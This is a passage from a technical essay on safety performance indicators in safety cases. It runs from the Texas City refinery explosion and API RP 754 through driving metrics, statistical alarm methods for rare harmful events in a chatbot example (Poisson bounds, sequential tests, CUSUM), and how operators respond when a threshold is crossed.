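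The calculation is much less discouraging for a dangerous fleet, which would have enough collisions to show quite quickly that it is unsafe. Perren and colleagues therefore still recommend counting collisions, injuries and other realised hazards such as fires. They also warn that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that records it, which would make a fleet's crashes look less severe than they were.

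Leading indicators supply more data than lagging ones, and supply it earlier, but they are useful only if they predict harm. Hard braking may mean that the car noticed a pedestrian late, or that a child ran into the road and the car reacted perfectly. A car that crosses a line to let an ambulance through breaks a traffic rule but is probably right to do so. Perren and colleagues accept that nobody had yet established how well their proposed leading indicators correlate with harm, or could do so before the vehicles were in use.

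The Joint Research Centre's *Safety Performance Indicators*, European guidance for sites with major chemical hazards, notes that outcome indicators can't show why a result occurred. Activities indicators, its term for leading ones, can't show that a site is doing everything necessary, because they cover only the actions that somebody chose to measure. The guidance recommends a balance of the two, linked where possible. For example, a plant could track both the share of relief valves tested on time and the number that fail when needed.

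### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit when a distillation tower flooded with hydrocarbons and the pressure rose too high. Liquid shot out of a vent stack, and a series of explosions killed 15 workers and injured 180 others, according to *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion*, a report by the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the US agency that investigates chemical accidents. The CSB reported that all 15 died in or near work trailers, some as close as 121 feet (37 metres) to the drum that vented the liquid.

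In Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, Merritt, who chaired the CSB, criticised BP for measuring its safety record by injuries to individuals, which come from causes such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents. The injury rate gave a misleading picture of process safety, which is the prevention of large releases, fires and explosions. According to ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007), the CSB found that the injury rate got most of the attention while the process safety programme had serious deficiencies. The refinery had 23 deaths in the 30 years before the disaster and many releases of hazardous material. BP's inquiry concluded that the plant had no adequate early warning system, as EHS Today's *BP* reported.

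The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, also relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on sites where they were high. A CSB investigator told Oil & Gas Journal that the agency made only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998.

BP relied on an injury rate that was a lagging indicator of slips and falls and almost useless for predicting explosions, because tripping on a staircase does not lead to a flooded tower. The refinery's releases were on the path to an explosion, so they were leading indicators of one as well as lagging indicators of lost containment, and they had been a warning for years. The position of the trailers was another warning, but it could not show up in the injury rate until the day of the explosion.

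### Four tiers for refineries

The CSB recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil and gas trade association, work with the refinery workers' union on a standard for process safety indicators. API responded in 2010 with Recommended Practice 754, *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries*. It excludes slips, trips and falls unless they are directly connected with the response to a release, so companies can no longer use a low injury rate as a measure of process safety.

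The standard sorts indicators into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 are lagging and tiers 3 and 4 are leading. The examples below come from training slides by API (2024).

| Tier | What it counts | Examples | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences | A death or an injury that keeps a worker off work; fire damage above $100,000 | Public reporting |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A recordable injury; fire damage above $2,500 | Public reporting |
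| 3 | Challenges to the barriers that stop short of tiers 1 and 2 | Running a unit outside its safe limits; a safety system having to step in | Internal |
| 4 | How well people carry out the safety work | Late equipment inspections; unfinished corrective actions; missed training | Internal |

The Texas City explosion would belong in tier 1. If operators had overfilled the tower on an earlier occasion and lowered the level before anything escaped, that would have been a tier 3 event. Overdue repairs to the tower's instruments would have counted as tier 4.

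API (2026) announced the fourth and latest edition on 6 August 2026. This edition keeps the four tiers and refines how companies assess fires, explosions and releases that don't ignite. It also adjusts the cost thresholds for inflation, so the dollar figures in the table are out of date.

API converts counts of tier 1 and tier 2 events into rates by multiplying them by 200,000 and dividing by hours worked, which gives roughly the number of events per 100 full-time workers per year. Hours worked are easy to collect but are a rather poor measure of exposure to explosions. For example, a refinery that brings in extra painters for the summer adds hours, which lowers its rate without making any unit safer.

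The CSB had asked for both leading and lagging indicators suitable for nationwide public reporting, but only the two lagging tiers are meant for the public, because API considers tier 3 and tier 4 indicators too specific to each facility for comparisons across the industry. That is a good reason not to rank refineries by them but a weaker one for not publishing them, since neighbours could still learn something if one refinery's safety systems were activated twice as often this year as last year.

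### Comparing predictions with results

According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 does not allow a maker to rely on lagging indicators alone, so the maker also needs indicators that predict mishaps. If a safety case relied only on crash counts, people would have to be hurt before anyone learned that a claim was false.

The standard also highly recommends, but does not require, that makers use leading metrics to estimate the risk that remains after their safety measures. They should then compare those predictions with the lagging results and keep recalibrating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety case allows one collision per ten million kilometres and assumes that one missed detection in 500 ends in a collision. The threshold is then 50 missed detections per million kilometres. In its first year the fleet drives 20 million kilometres and logs 800 missed detections, or 40 per million,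 which is below the threshold. At one collision per 500 missed detections, the fleet should have had one or two collisions, but it had eight.

If a missed detection came before all eight collisions, the true ratio is nearer one in 100, and the threshold has to drop from 50 to 10. But if in most of the collisions the car detected the other vehicle and then misjudged its speed, a lower threshold would help little, and the fleet would need a new indicator for speed estimates. Recalibration therefore requires investigating the individual collisions as well as comparing the totals.

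A collision count below the prediction is harder to judge. A year without collisions would give the maker weak evidence for raising the threshold, because the prediction was only one or two. Practical drift also begins when people relax limits after an uneventful period.

### Testing a leading indicator

Perren and colleagues suggest first looking at the individual events an indicator picks up. They imagine a trigger where 10% of the events are collisions, 60% are clear risks such as near collisions, and 30% are false alarms. This trigger finds seven times as many useful events as counting collisions alone. A second trigger, whose events are 10% collisions and 90% false alarms, adds nothing to counting collisions.

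The factor of seven is valid only if near collisions are informative about collisions, which needs its own evidence. The check also leaves out collisions that never set off the trigger. A trigger could have very few false alarms and still miss most collisions, so analysts should count how many collisions it preceded.

Three further tests look at whether the indicator predicts harm across a whole fleet.

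Analysts check whether a leading indicator correlates with harm by comparing the two across cities, fleets or software versions. For example, a software version that comes too close to other cars twice as often as another should also collide more. Heavy traffic raises both numbers regardless of the software, so analysts have to compare data from similar conditions. Perren and colleagues propose splitting the data by factors that affect risk and dividing by exposure.

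This test needs collisions, but collisions are rare, which is why a leading indicator was wanted. Minor collisions can partly stand in for fatal ones. Human driving also provides data, with the truck baseline alone covering more than 3,700 crashes and 3.44 billion miles, but a correlation among human drivers may not hold for automated cars. Perren and colleagues include speed, acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) partly because these correlate strongly with safety in human drivers. An inattentive person often brakes late and hard, whereas a car that fails to detect a pedestrian at all may not brake, and its record will look smooth.

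A leading indicator needs enough lead time for people to collect the data, work out the cause and respond. Ratiu and colleagues list this as a weak point, because nobody can guarantee in advance that there will be enough time. Perren and colleagues expect 6 to 12 months to be a reasonable period for adding up data. An indicator that needs six months of data cannot warn in time of a software fault that will injure someone within two months, even if it correlates perfectly with injuries in the long run.

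If an indicator lies on the causal path to harm, improving it should reduce the harm. But refineries that complete their training on time may have fewer releases because they are well run, and making a badly run refinery complete its training might change very little. A company can test this by intervening to improve the indicator at some sites before others, or in part of a fleet, and comparing the harm. The result matters most when managers plan to use the indicator as a target. An indicator that only correlates with harm can still work as a warning, as long as nobody tries to change the indicator itself.

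### How far driving metrics disagree

None of these tests has yet settled which metric to use for automated driving. Perren and colleagues' ideal list has seven groups of leading indicators, including how reliably the vehicle detects objects. Their list for immediate use has four, chosen partly because the data were available: closeness to other road users, disengagements (the vehicle leaving automated mode), speed and acceleration data, and traffic offences. This shorter list omits object detection, which matters directly to many claims in a safety case.

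Singh and colleagues, working for the US road safety regulator, compared 33 published metrics in 51 variants. They considered only one car following another on a straight road, one of the simplest traffic situations. One dataset came from ordinary driving on German highways and the other from standard tests of driver-assistance systems, which included collisions and near misses. They scored how often each pair of metrics agreed, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). The average score was 0.650, with a standard deviation of 0.262.

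Much of the disagreement between metrics comes from their different assumptions. Time to collision, one of the most widely used, is the gap between two cars divided by the speed at which it is closing. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, 20 metres apart, the gap isn't closing, so this metric indicates no danger. Other metrics are based on what would happen if the car in front braked hard. If both cars can brake equally hard and the one behind takes 0.75 seconds to respond, it covers 22.5 metres before braking and hits the car in front. With a response time of 0.117 seconds, it covers only 3.5 metres before braking and stops safely. Singh and colleagues tested variants of one metric, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, with both of these response times.

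Numerical metrics agreed least on the highway data, with an average score of 0.516. Metrics that only classify moments as safe or unsafe reached 0.924 on the test data, but part of that agreement is probably automatic. Two metrics that each classify 99% of moments as safe will agree at least 98% of the time, even if they never flag the same moment.

The test data also allow a small check against actual collisions. Singh and colleagues report results for five cars, two of which collided much more often than the others. Ten of the metric variants measure the share of moments that were unsafe, and nine of those ten ranked these two cars as the most dangerous. Six of the ten ranked the car with the second-highest collision rate as the worst. All ten also rated a car that had never collided as more dangerous than one that had, so a maker using any of them as its only leading indicator would have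 ranked those two cars in the opposite order to their collision records. The car that had collided did so at only about a ninth of the highest rate, so it may have been unlucky, and five cars in staged tests are too few to judge a metric by.

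## How can a threshold crossing be detected when events are few and data are noisy?

An indicator that counts rare events can cross its threshold or stay within it by chance. Suppose a chatbot's safety case claims that at most one conversation in a million leads to a harmful event, such as somebody acting on dangerous medical advice. The simplest indicator divides the events so far by the conversations so far and compares the result with one per million. Even if the true rate is exactly one per million, which meets the claim, there is a 63% chance that the first event comes within the first million conversations. The measured rate would then exceed the limit, and the indicator would raise a false alarm.

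Jaradat and Punnekkat, in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, compare raw rates in this way. They monitor the hardware of driverless factory vehicles and flag a component as soon as its observed failure rate reaches a maximum. For the vehicles' control system, the maximum is 3.41 failures per trillion hours. At that rate, a thousand vehicles running continuously would average one failure in about 33,000 years, so a single failure is strong evidence against the assumed rate. The chatbot's claim is different because it allows for some events, and a few of them will sometimes come early.

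### How much exposure a claim needs

Statisticians usually describe rare events with the Poisson model, which assumes that events occur independently and at a constant rate. If m is the expected number of events (the rate multiplied by the exposure), the probability of seeing exactly k events is:

```
P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!
```

With no events, this reduces to e^(−m). Suppose the chatbot has held 3 million conversations without a harmful event. If the true rate were one per million, m would be 3, and the probability of seeing no events would be e^(−3), or 4.98%. Any higher rate would make that probability lower. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about one per million (more precisely, 0.9986). The bound falls to exactly one per million after 2.996 million conversations without a harmful event.

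*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same calculation to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, or about one per 92 million. A fleet would have to drive three times that distance, 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A test fleet of a hundred cars would need more than a decade to drive that far, as it would for the British death rate, whereas a busy chatbot could hold 3 million conversations in days.

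Requiring a clean record is a harsh test, though, because a chatbot with half the permitted rate would get through 3 million conversations without an event only 22% of the time. An indicator also has a different purpose, which is to detect when the rate has become too high. Suppose the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to two events per million conversations, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. The team would need at least 9.06 million conversations, with an alarm at 15 or more events. With 9 million conversations, the same alarm level gives a false alarm 4.1% of the time and detects a doubled rate 79.2% of the time.

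Many planning formulas replace the Poisson distribution with the normal one because it is easier to handle. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two car-industry studies for this, because the approximation is inaccurate when crashes are few. Kalra and Paddock's RAND study uses it only where more than 30 events are expected, so the criticism matters less for its figures than for small counts like the chatbot's. Under the normal formula, 8 million conversations are enough for the chatbot, with an alarm at 13 events, but the real false-alarm rate would be about 6.5% instead of 5%.

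Ignoring the chance of missing a real difference causes a bigger error. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it takes 5 billion miles to show that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, but a fleet that really is 20% safer would have only an even chance of passing that test. Raising the chance to 80% takes more than 11 billion miles.

### Why weekly checks mislead

These error rates apply to a single test on a fixed amount of data, but a team with a live dashboard will test much more often. If it tests each week's conversations separately, with a 5% false-alarm rate each time, and the tests are independent, a chatbot that meets its claim has a 93% chance (1 − 0.95^52) of at least one false alarm in a year.

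Because events are counted in whole numbers, an alarm threshold usually can't give a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%. At a million conversations a week, an alarm at three events has a weekly false-alarm rate of 8%, and an alarm at four has 1.9%. Choosing four cuts the chance of a false alarm during the year to 63%, but each weekly test detects a doubled event rate only one time in seven.

Testing the running total every week is also misleading. Successive tests share most of their data, so the yearly chance of a false alarm is lower than for separate tests, but it still grows with every test and approaches certainty if testing continues long enough. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe this "peeking" at Netflix, where they worked. In canary testing, Netflix first gives a new software version to a small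 random group of users and compares it with the old version. Its tool used statistical tests designed to be run once, but developers ran them repeatedly to catch faults early, since a single early test can miss small faults and a single late one lets large faults do harm in the meantime.

### Tests designed for repeated looks

Statisticians have known how to avoid this problem since the 1940s, when Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test. It compares two specific rates, here one per million and two per million, and anyone can check it after every event. After k events in n million conversations, the data are 2^k × e^(−n) times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower one. The logarithm of this ratio is a running score:

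```
score = 0.693 × k − n
```

Each event adds 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) to the score, and each million conversations subtracts 1. For a 5% false-alarm rate and a 20% miss rate, Wald's rule raises an alarm when the score reaches ln(0.80/0.05), or 2.77, and decides in favour of the lower rate when it falls to ln(0.20/0.95), or −1.56. After 3 million conversations, an alarm requires nine events. With no events, the test ends after 1.56 million conversations. On average it needs roughly 5 million, compared with 9 million for the fixed test. A decision in favour of the lower rate means only that one per million fits the data better than two per million, which is weaker than a 95% bound.

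The test stops once it has decided, but a chatbot can get worse afterwards. A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) deals with this by using the same score and never letting it fall below zero:

```
new score = max(0, old score + 0.693 × new events
                     − new conversations in millions)
```

A year of good results therefore builds up no credit that could hide a later deterioration. Any CUSUM will give a false alarm eventually, so people judge one by its average run length, which is the average exposure before it raises an alarm. For the chatbot, the Poisson model gives these values, starting from a score of zero:

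| Alarm when the score reaches | Average run at one per million (false alarm) | Average run at two per million (real alarm) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.77 | 53 million | 5.3 million |
| 3.47 | 116 million | 7.1 million |
| 4.16 | 245 million | 8.8 million |
| 4.85 | 505 million | 10.6 million |

Moving down one row in the table roughly doubles the wait for a false alarm but delays a real alarm by less than 2 million conversations.

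A CUSUM is worse at detecting changes it isn't tuned for. The score rises on average only if the rate is above 1.44 per million, where the additions outweigh the subtractions. At 1.2 per million the claim is false, but the score tends to fall back to zero. A rise to ten per million, by contrast, would usually raise an alarm in well under a million conversations. *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* (2024) reports simulations with the same pattern, in which a chart tuned to a large change reacted much faster when the change really was large.

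A confidence sequence estimates the rate instead of choosing between two values. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at one sample size chosen in advance. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define a confidence sequence as a series of intervals that is valid at all times together. The difference is in where "for every n" stands, as *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out:

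```
Ordinary interval:    for every n, P(interval n contains the rate) ≥ 95%
Confidence sequence:  P(for every n, interval n contains the rate) ≥ 95%
```

So a team can look whenever it likes and stop whenever it likes. One way to construct such a sequence for the chatbot is to average Wald's ratio over many alternative rates instead of using only two per million. If the weights on the alternatives fall off exponentially with a mean of one per million, the averaged ratio for a candidate rate r is:

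```
M = k! × e^(r × n) / (r^k × (1 + n)^(k + 1))
```

If r is the true rate, the chance that M ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the sequence includes every rate for which M is below 20. With no events, lowering the upper bound to one per million takes 4.7 million conversations, compared with 3 million for a single look. After 9 million conversations, ruling out a rate of one per million takes 21 events, compared with 15 for the single test. Being able to look at any time requires this extra evidence, which seems worthwhile for an indicator that people watch continuously.

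### What engineers believed beforehand

The methods so far use only field data, but engineers will have tested the chatbot before release. Bayesian updating can combine the two, as in the runway calculation, if the engineers express what they knew beforehand as a number of events in some amount of exposure.

Suppose that, based on their tests, the engineers start with a prior (what they believe before seeing field data) equivalent to one event in 10 million conversations. The chatbot then has five events in its first million conversations in the field. The updated estimate is six events in 11 million, or 0.55 per million, which is still within the claim. But if the true rate were one per million, five or more events in a million conversations would occur less than 0.4% of the time. If the engineers had started with a prior equivalent to one event in one million, the estimate would be three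 per million, so the choice of prior determines which side of the threshold the estimate falls on.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that nobody has grounds for the complete probability distribution that ordinary Bayesian updating needs. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, asks an assessor for less. The assessor states an engineering goal, such as a rate 100 times lower than the claim, and how confident they are that the system has met it. Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the lowest confidence in the claim. With no events, that worst case puts all the remaining doubt just above the claimed limit:

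```
confidence in the claim = θ / (θ + (1 − θ) × e^(−(p − g) × n))

θ = prior confidence that the system meets the goal
p = claimed limit,  g = goal  (both per million)
```

For the chatbot, p is 1 and g is 0.01. An assessor who starts out 90% confident needs 0.75 million event-free conversations to reach 95% confidence in the claim, and one who starts out 10% confident needs 5.2 million. Starting at 50% gives 2.97 million, almost the same as the classical answer. Zhao and colleagues find the same spread when they redo RAND's calculation. The assessor who starts out 90% confident needs 69 million miles and the one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million, compared with RAND's 275 million. The method never supports a claim stricter than the goal, however many event-free miles are driven.

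A single event changes the result much more than it would in a classical test. Suppose the assessor also accepts that the chatbot's true rate might be as low as one per trillion. At that rate an event would be almost impossible, so in the worst case an event almost certainly comes from a bad chatbot. After one event, the 90% confident assessor needs 14.6 million conversations, about 19 times as many as with no events. This is reasonable when deciding whether to trust a system, but it makes the method a poor alarm, because even a chatbot at half its permitted rate will eventually produce an event and confidence will then fall sharply.

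### Ten operations on a runway

The runway indicator shows how little can be learned from a small sample. Denney and Pai allow at most two failures of the perception failover in ten operations. If this barrier works exactly as well as it did in testing, with an integrity of 0.75, the probability of zero, one or two failures is 5.6% + 18.8% + 28.2%, or 52.6%. It would therefore still cross the threshold 47.4% of the time.

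A limit this strict makes sense for confirming that the barrier is at least as good as its test record, because passing is some evidence in the barrier's favour. It is far too sensitive to use as an alarm, because even a barrier with an integrity of 0.825, the value Denney and Pai aimed for, would cross the threshold a quarter of the time.

Four failures in ten, the result in their example after operators relaxed the barrier, are weak evidence too, since an unchanged barrier would fail four or more times in ten 22% of the time. Raising the alarm threshold to five failures lowers the false-alarm rate to 7.8%, but the alarm would then detect a drop in integrity from 0.75 to 0.6 only 37% of the time. To detect that drop 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate, the operators would need roughly 60 operations in which the barrier had to act.

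### Counts that are wrong to begin with

The calculations so far assume that somebody records every event. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that police reports understate injuries by 25% and crashes by 60%. A chatbot's developer may hear about an even smaller share of harmful events, since many users never report what happened after the conversation.

If the developer learns of only half the events, the upper bound supported by zero reports in 3 million conversations doubles to two per million. Detecting a rise in the rate also becomes harder. If the true rate doubles to two per million, the developer receives an average of nine reports in 9 million conversations, the same number it would receive at the permitted rate if every event were reported. An alarm set at 15 reports then has a 4% chance of catching the doubling, down from 79% with full reporting.

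If users always reported the same share of events, the count could be corrected. A changing share is worse because it can look like a change in harm. Suppose users report a quarter of events, and the developer then adds a prominent report button that raises the share to half. The count doubles although the chatbot causes no more harm. If people tire of reporting, the count falls while the harm continues. A CUSUM would then appear to show an improvement, because its score can rise only when someone observes a failure, as *CGR-CUSUM* (2022) notes for its own charts of medical failures.

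No test on the reports alone can separate these cases, so the developer needs an independent estimate of the share of events that users report. Reviewing random conversations won't provide one, since a sample of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of containing a one-in-a-million event. The developer could get a rough estimate from milder, more common events if it has reason to think users report them at about the same rate as serious ones. Automatic classifiers can count events without relying on users, but they make their own errors.

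The records can also lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a car's safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. If the log records that the monitor failed but not how, an assessor may make pessimistic assumptions about the type of failure. They show that this can still produce dangerously optimistic conclusions, because an assumption that is pessimistic in one respect may be optimistic in another.

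Clustered events break the model's assumption of independence. Suppose harmful events come in groups of five, because anyone who finds a way around the safeguards uses it five times. At an overall rate of one event per million conversations, 9 million conversations contain 1.8 groups on average. Three or more groups, which is 15 or more events, then occur often enough to raise the test's false-alarm rate from 4% to 27%. The developer can count groups instead of events, but then the claim in the safety case has to limit groups as well. Similarly, the blog Driverless Future criticises RAND for counting deaths when one crash can kill several people. Its figures are 35,091 deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes, and counting crashes would raise the 275 million miles to about 300 million.

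Dependence between tests also weakens evidence that a system is safe. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that assuming independence can produce the most optimistic confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs. Without that assumption, conservative confidence at first rises with failure-free testing, then falls towards zero, presumably because a very long run of successes can also mean that the tests keep repeating each other. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that the decline disappears if the system might be completely free of faults. An assessor might argue this for a simple nuclear protection system, but it is hard to imagine doing so for a chatbot.

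### New versions and new places

An update can change the rate, so strictly the count should start again with each version. A developer who releases a new version every month, at a million conversations a week, would never reach 9 million conversations on any version. If the developer carries over all the old data, it assumes the update made nothing worse, which is often what the indicator is supposed to check.

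Zhao and colleagues calculate how much testing a new version needs when evidence from the old one only partly carries over. Version A of a self-driving car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the confident assessor to accept it. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, B needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is more than A needed from scratch because the assessor had strong evidence that A met its engineering goal, but knows about B only that it is probably no worse than A. For the chatbot, the corresponding figures are about 0.2 million conversations at 99% confidence and 1.9 million at 80%.

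Moving an unchanged system to a new environment raises the same problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a car that has completed 200 scenarios without failure in its new setting. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises confidence from 0.844 to only about 0.899, and further old scenarios add very little.

If the old version is still available, running it alongside the new one is often better. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) gives sequential tests for this kind of canary test, treating logged errors as Poisson events. The comparison shows whether the update made things worse, but not whether either version meets the claim. If events occur once per million conversations, it also needs a lot of conversations on both versions.

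### Setting the threshold from the costs

The 5% and 80% in these examples are conventions. A team can instead choose the alarm level from what each mistake costs. To keep the sum simple, suppose the rate is either one or two per million. It is then worth raising an alarm after k events in n million conversations when:

```
2^k × e^(−n)  >  (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)
                 × (chance of one per million / chance of two per million)
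```

Suppose the team thinks beforehand that there is a 10% chance that the rate has doubled, and it makes one decision after 9 million conversations:

| A miss costs | Alarm at | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as a false alarm | 17 events | 1.1% | 38% |
| 5 times as much | 14 events | 7.4% | 14% |
| 20 times as much | 12 events | 20% | 5.5% |

The conventional alarm at 15 events is the best choice only if a miss is between 2.2 and 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm. For an indicator tied to serious injuries, that ratio seems much too low.

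It also matters which mistake the test limits to 5%. Kalra and Paddock allow a 5% risk of concluding that a fleet is safer than human drivers when it isn't, and a 20% risk of failing to recognise a safer fleet. The chatbot's test instead allows a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a doubled rate. A team that copies the usual numbers into an alarm therefore accepts a higher risk of missing harm to users than of investigating unnecessarily.

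To set a CUSUM's threshold, the team can weigh false alarms against the additional harmful events that a later alarm would allow. At a million conversations a week, raising the threshold from 3.47 to 4.16 cuts false alarms from 0.45 to 0.21 a year. It also delays detection of a doubled event rate by nearly 1.8 million conversations, which means nearly 1.8 more harmful events each time the rate doubles. If the rate doubles once every two years, the higher threshold leads to about 0.9 more harmful events and 0.24 fewer false alarms a year. The lower threshold is then better if preventing one harmful event is worth at least about a quarter as much as avoiding one false alarm.

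## What should happen when a threshold is crossed?

An alarm improves safety only if somebody responds to it, and people respond better if they have agreed on most of the response beforehand. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on trustworthy robots, recommends writing down five things for every condition that a maker monitors: the assumption it checks, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event. Deriving an indicator settles the first three. If nobody has settled the other two, people will argue about them after a crossing, when those who run the system have every reason to hope that nothing is wrong.

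### From alarm to closure

In the earlier pedestrian monitor example, again with invented numbers, the requirement allows five missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles, the tests found two, and the trigger is 2.2. In one month the fleet drives 100,000 miles and misses 300 pedestrians, or three per 1,000 miles.

The engineers first check the data. A fleet at the trigger rate would miss about 220 pedestrians over that distance, and chance alone would almost never produce 300. But the count comes from a proxy, such as disagreement between sensors, and a software update could have raised it by changing what the cars log. The cars keep driving while the engineers check, so somebody has to decide whether to restrict them before anyone knows the cause.

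Next, the engineers look for every claim that the crossing affects. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy call this an impact assessment and say it should cover at least every branch of the argument that refers to the trigger. If the threshold for missed pedestrians is crossed, the test and design evidence supporting that claim may be wrong. Operating conditions may also differ from those in the tests, which would contradict a separate claim that has its own monitor. Higher in the argument, the risk of hitting a pedestrian may be greater than the safety case states.

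A crossed threshold may affect claims that aren't linked to the indicator. If a camera drifts out of calibration faster than the design assumed, the crossing casts doubt on every subsystem that uses the camera, including those whose part of the argument doesn't cover drift. Engineers therefore need a record of the components that each claim depends on, as well as the indicators attached to it. A false claim removes some support for the claims above it but doesn't make them false.

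The engineers then look for the cause. The possibilities Hawkins and Ryan Conmy list include a changed environment, an underperforming subsystem and a badly chosen trigger. The problem may affect the whole fleet or only one region. Suppose the engineers split the data by city. In the cities where the fleet has driven since launch, it missed 160 pedestrians in 80,000 miles, or two per 1,000 miles, just as in the tests. In a newly added city it missed 140 in 20,000 miles, or seven per 1,000 miles. The fleet average of three was within the limit of five, but the rate in the new city was not, so engineers who closed the review because of the average would have missed the problem.

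The operator then either rebuts the counter-evidence or acts on it. A rebuttal is a documented reason why the crossing doesn't undermine the safety case. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy would add the rebuttal to the argument, next to the challenge it answers.

If there is no good rebuttal, the operator's options range from lowering speeds to keeping the vehicles out of certain areas to grounding the fleet. Ratiu and colleagues divide responses into changes to operations, changes to the system, and changes to the safety case and its indicators. In the example, the operator could withdraw from the new city, retrain the detector on images from its streets, and give each city its own indicator so that averaging across cities doesn't hide the next problem. How quickly the operator must act depends on the size of the fleet and how much the risk has risen.

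The safety case has to change immediately, before the fix is ready. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy ask for an interim version that states the new limits in its top-level claim, and another update once the operator has resolved the issue. Otherwise, the cars would run under an argument the operator knows is partly false.

The most drastic action isn't always the safest. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that a robot that is balancing or supporting a person can hurt someone by stopping suddenly. Robotaxis in San Francisco have blocked fire engines by stopping. A fallback mode also needs its own stated limits, because a car driving at 20 mph on a freeway creates hazards that it wouldn't at normal speed.

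The survey would allow normal operation to resume only once the operator has resolved the condition and somebody with authority has renewed permission. In the new city, field data can easily show whether the condition is resolved, since another 20,000 miles should produce about 40 missed pedestrians if the fix worked and 140 if it didn't. Rare events require much more data. The chatbot in the earlier example needed about 9 million conversations to detect a doubled rate of harm, and would need a similar number to confirm that the rate has fallen back. In such cases the decision to resume has to depend mostly on tests of the fix, with field data as a later check. The survey calls for new work only on the claims, assumptions and tests that an observation affects, not for complete recertification each time.

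### Does a crossing falsify the claim or open a review?

Koopman and Kane hold that a crossing means the associated claim is false and the maker should update the safety argument. For Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, a crossing starts an assessment that may end with a documented rebuttal. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy aren't entirely consistent, because they write that triggers mark the point beyond which the safety case can be considered no longer valid, but give examples in which a crossing would lead only to a note.

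Some of the disagreement disappears if each threshold is tied to the right claim. Crossing 2.2 disproves the claim that the car detects pedestrians about as well as it did in testing, and crossing 5 disproves the claim that it meets its requirement. If the safety case contains both claims, each with its own indicator, both pairs of writers should agree that a rate of 3 disproves only the first.

They would still disagree about what to do with the false claim. On Koopman and Kane's reading, engineers have to remove it or replace it with a weaker one, even if the car as a whole is safe. On the other reading, they can leave the claim in place and attach a rebuttal. The difference matters because an engineer who later relies on the claim for another purpose may never read the rebuttal.

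If a crossing falsifies the claim, the threshold comparison has to account for all the uncertainty. With a raw-count threshold like the runway failover's, which a sound barrier would cross nearly half the time, engineers would often discard a true claim. They can avoid this by requiring strong statistical evidence before the indicator turns false, but the alarm then comes later, when the claim may already have been false for months. Each crossing also forces a revision, which gives the maker a reason to choose loose thresholds.

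An early, noisy threshold can be used to trigger a review, because people then sort the real problems from the false alarms. But this only works if the threshold is far enough from the requirement to leave time to finish the review, and if someone has decided in advance what counts as a good rebuttal to an alarm. The main risk is that reviewers will accept weak rebuttals.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's examples illustrate the risk. One possible rebuttal is that there have been no significant incidents. Suppose one missed pedestrian in 500 ends in a collision. The fleet's 300 misses would then cause 0.6 collisions on average, with a 55% chance of none. At the tested rate, there would be 200 misses and a 67% chance of no collisions. A month without collisions is therefore very weak evidence that nothing has changed.

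Another of their rebuttals is that other subsystems are making up for the shortfall. This one is better because engineers can test it, though the safety case may already rely on the same redundancy elsewhere. They also suggest arguing that the crossing came from unusual conditions that are unlikely to recur. This is a prediction, so it would be safer to record it as a new claim with its own indicator, such as a limit on how often those conditions appear.

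A maker can combine the two readings by using two thresholds. In the example, a rate of 2.2 would trigger a review, and a rate of five would trigger an immediate restriction on the cars, before any rebuttal is considered. The indicator for the new city would have crossed both thresholds.

### Indicators about the indicators

Relying on indicators is itself an argument, and it can fail like any other. Ratiu and colleagues write it out. Their top claim is that the maker's indicators, run as part of its safety management system, keep the safety case valid throughout the life of the product. Three claims support it:

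- The set of indicators is sufficient. Lagging indicators capture every incident, loss and near miss of the whole vehicle, leading ones predict losses early enough to respond, and the important parts of the safety case all have indicators.
- The maker collects crossings dependably and analyses them in time, with a search for the root cause of each one.
- The response is adequate.

Ratiu and colleagues then raise eleven challenges to this argument and propose eight "meta-SPIs", or indicators about the indicators, to detect when a challenge has come true.

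| Challenge | Warning sign |
|---|---|
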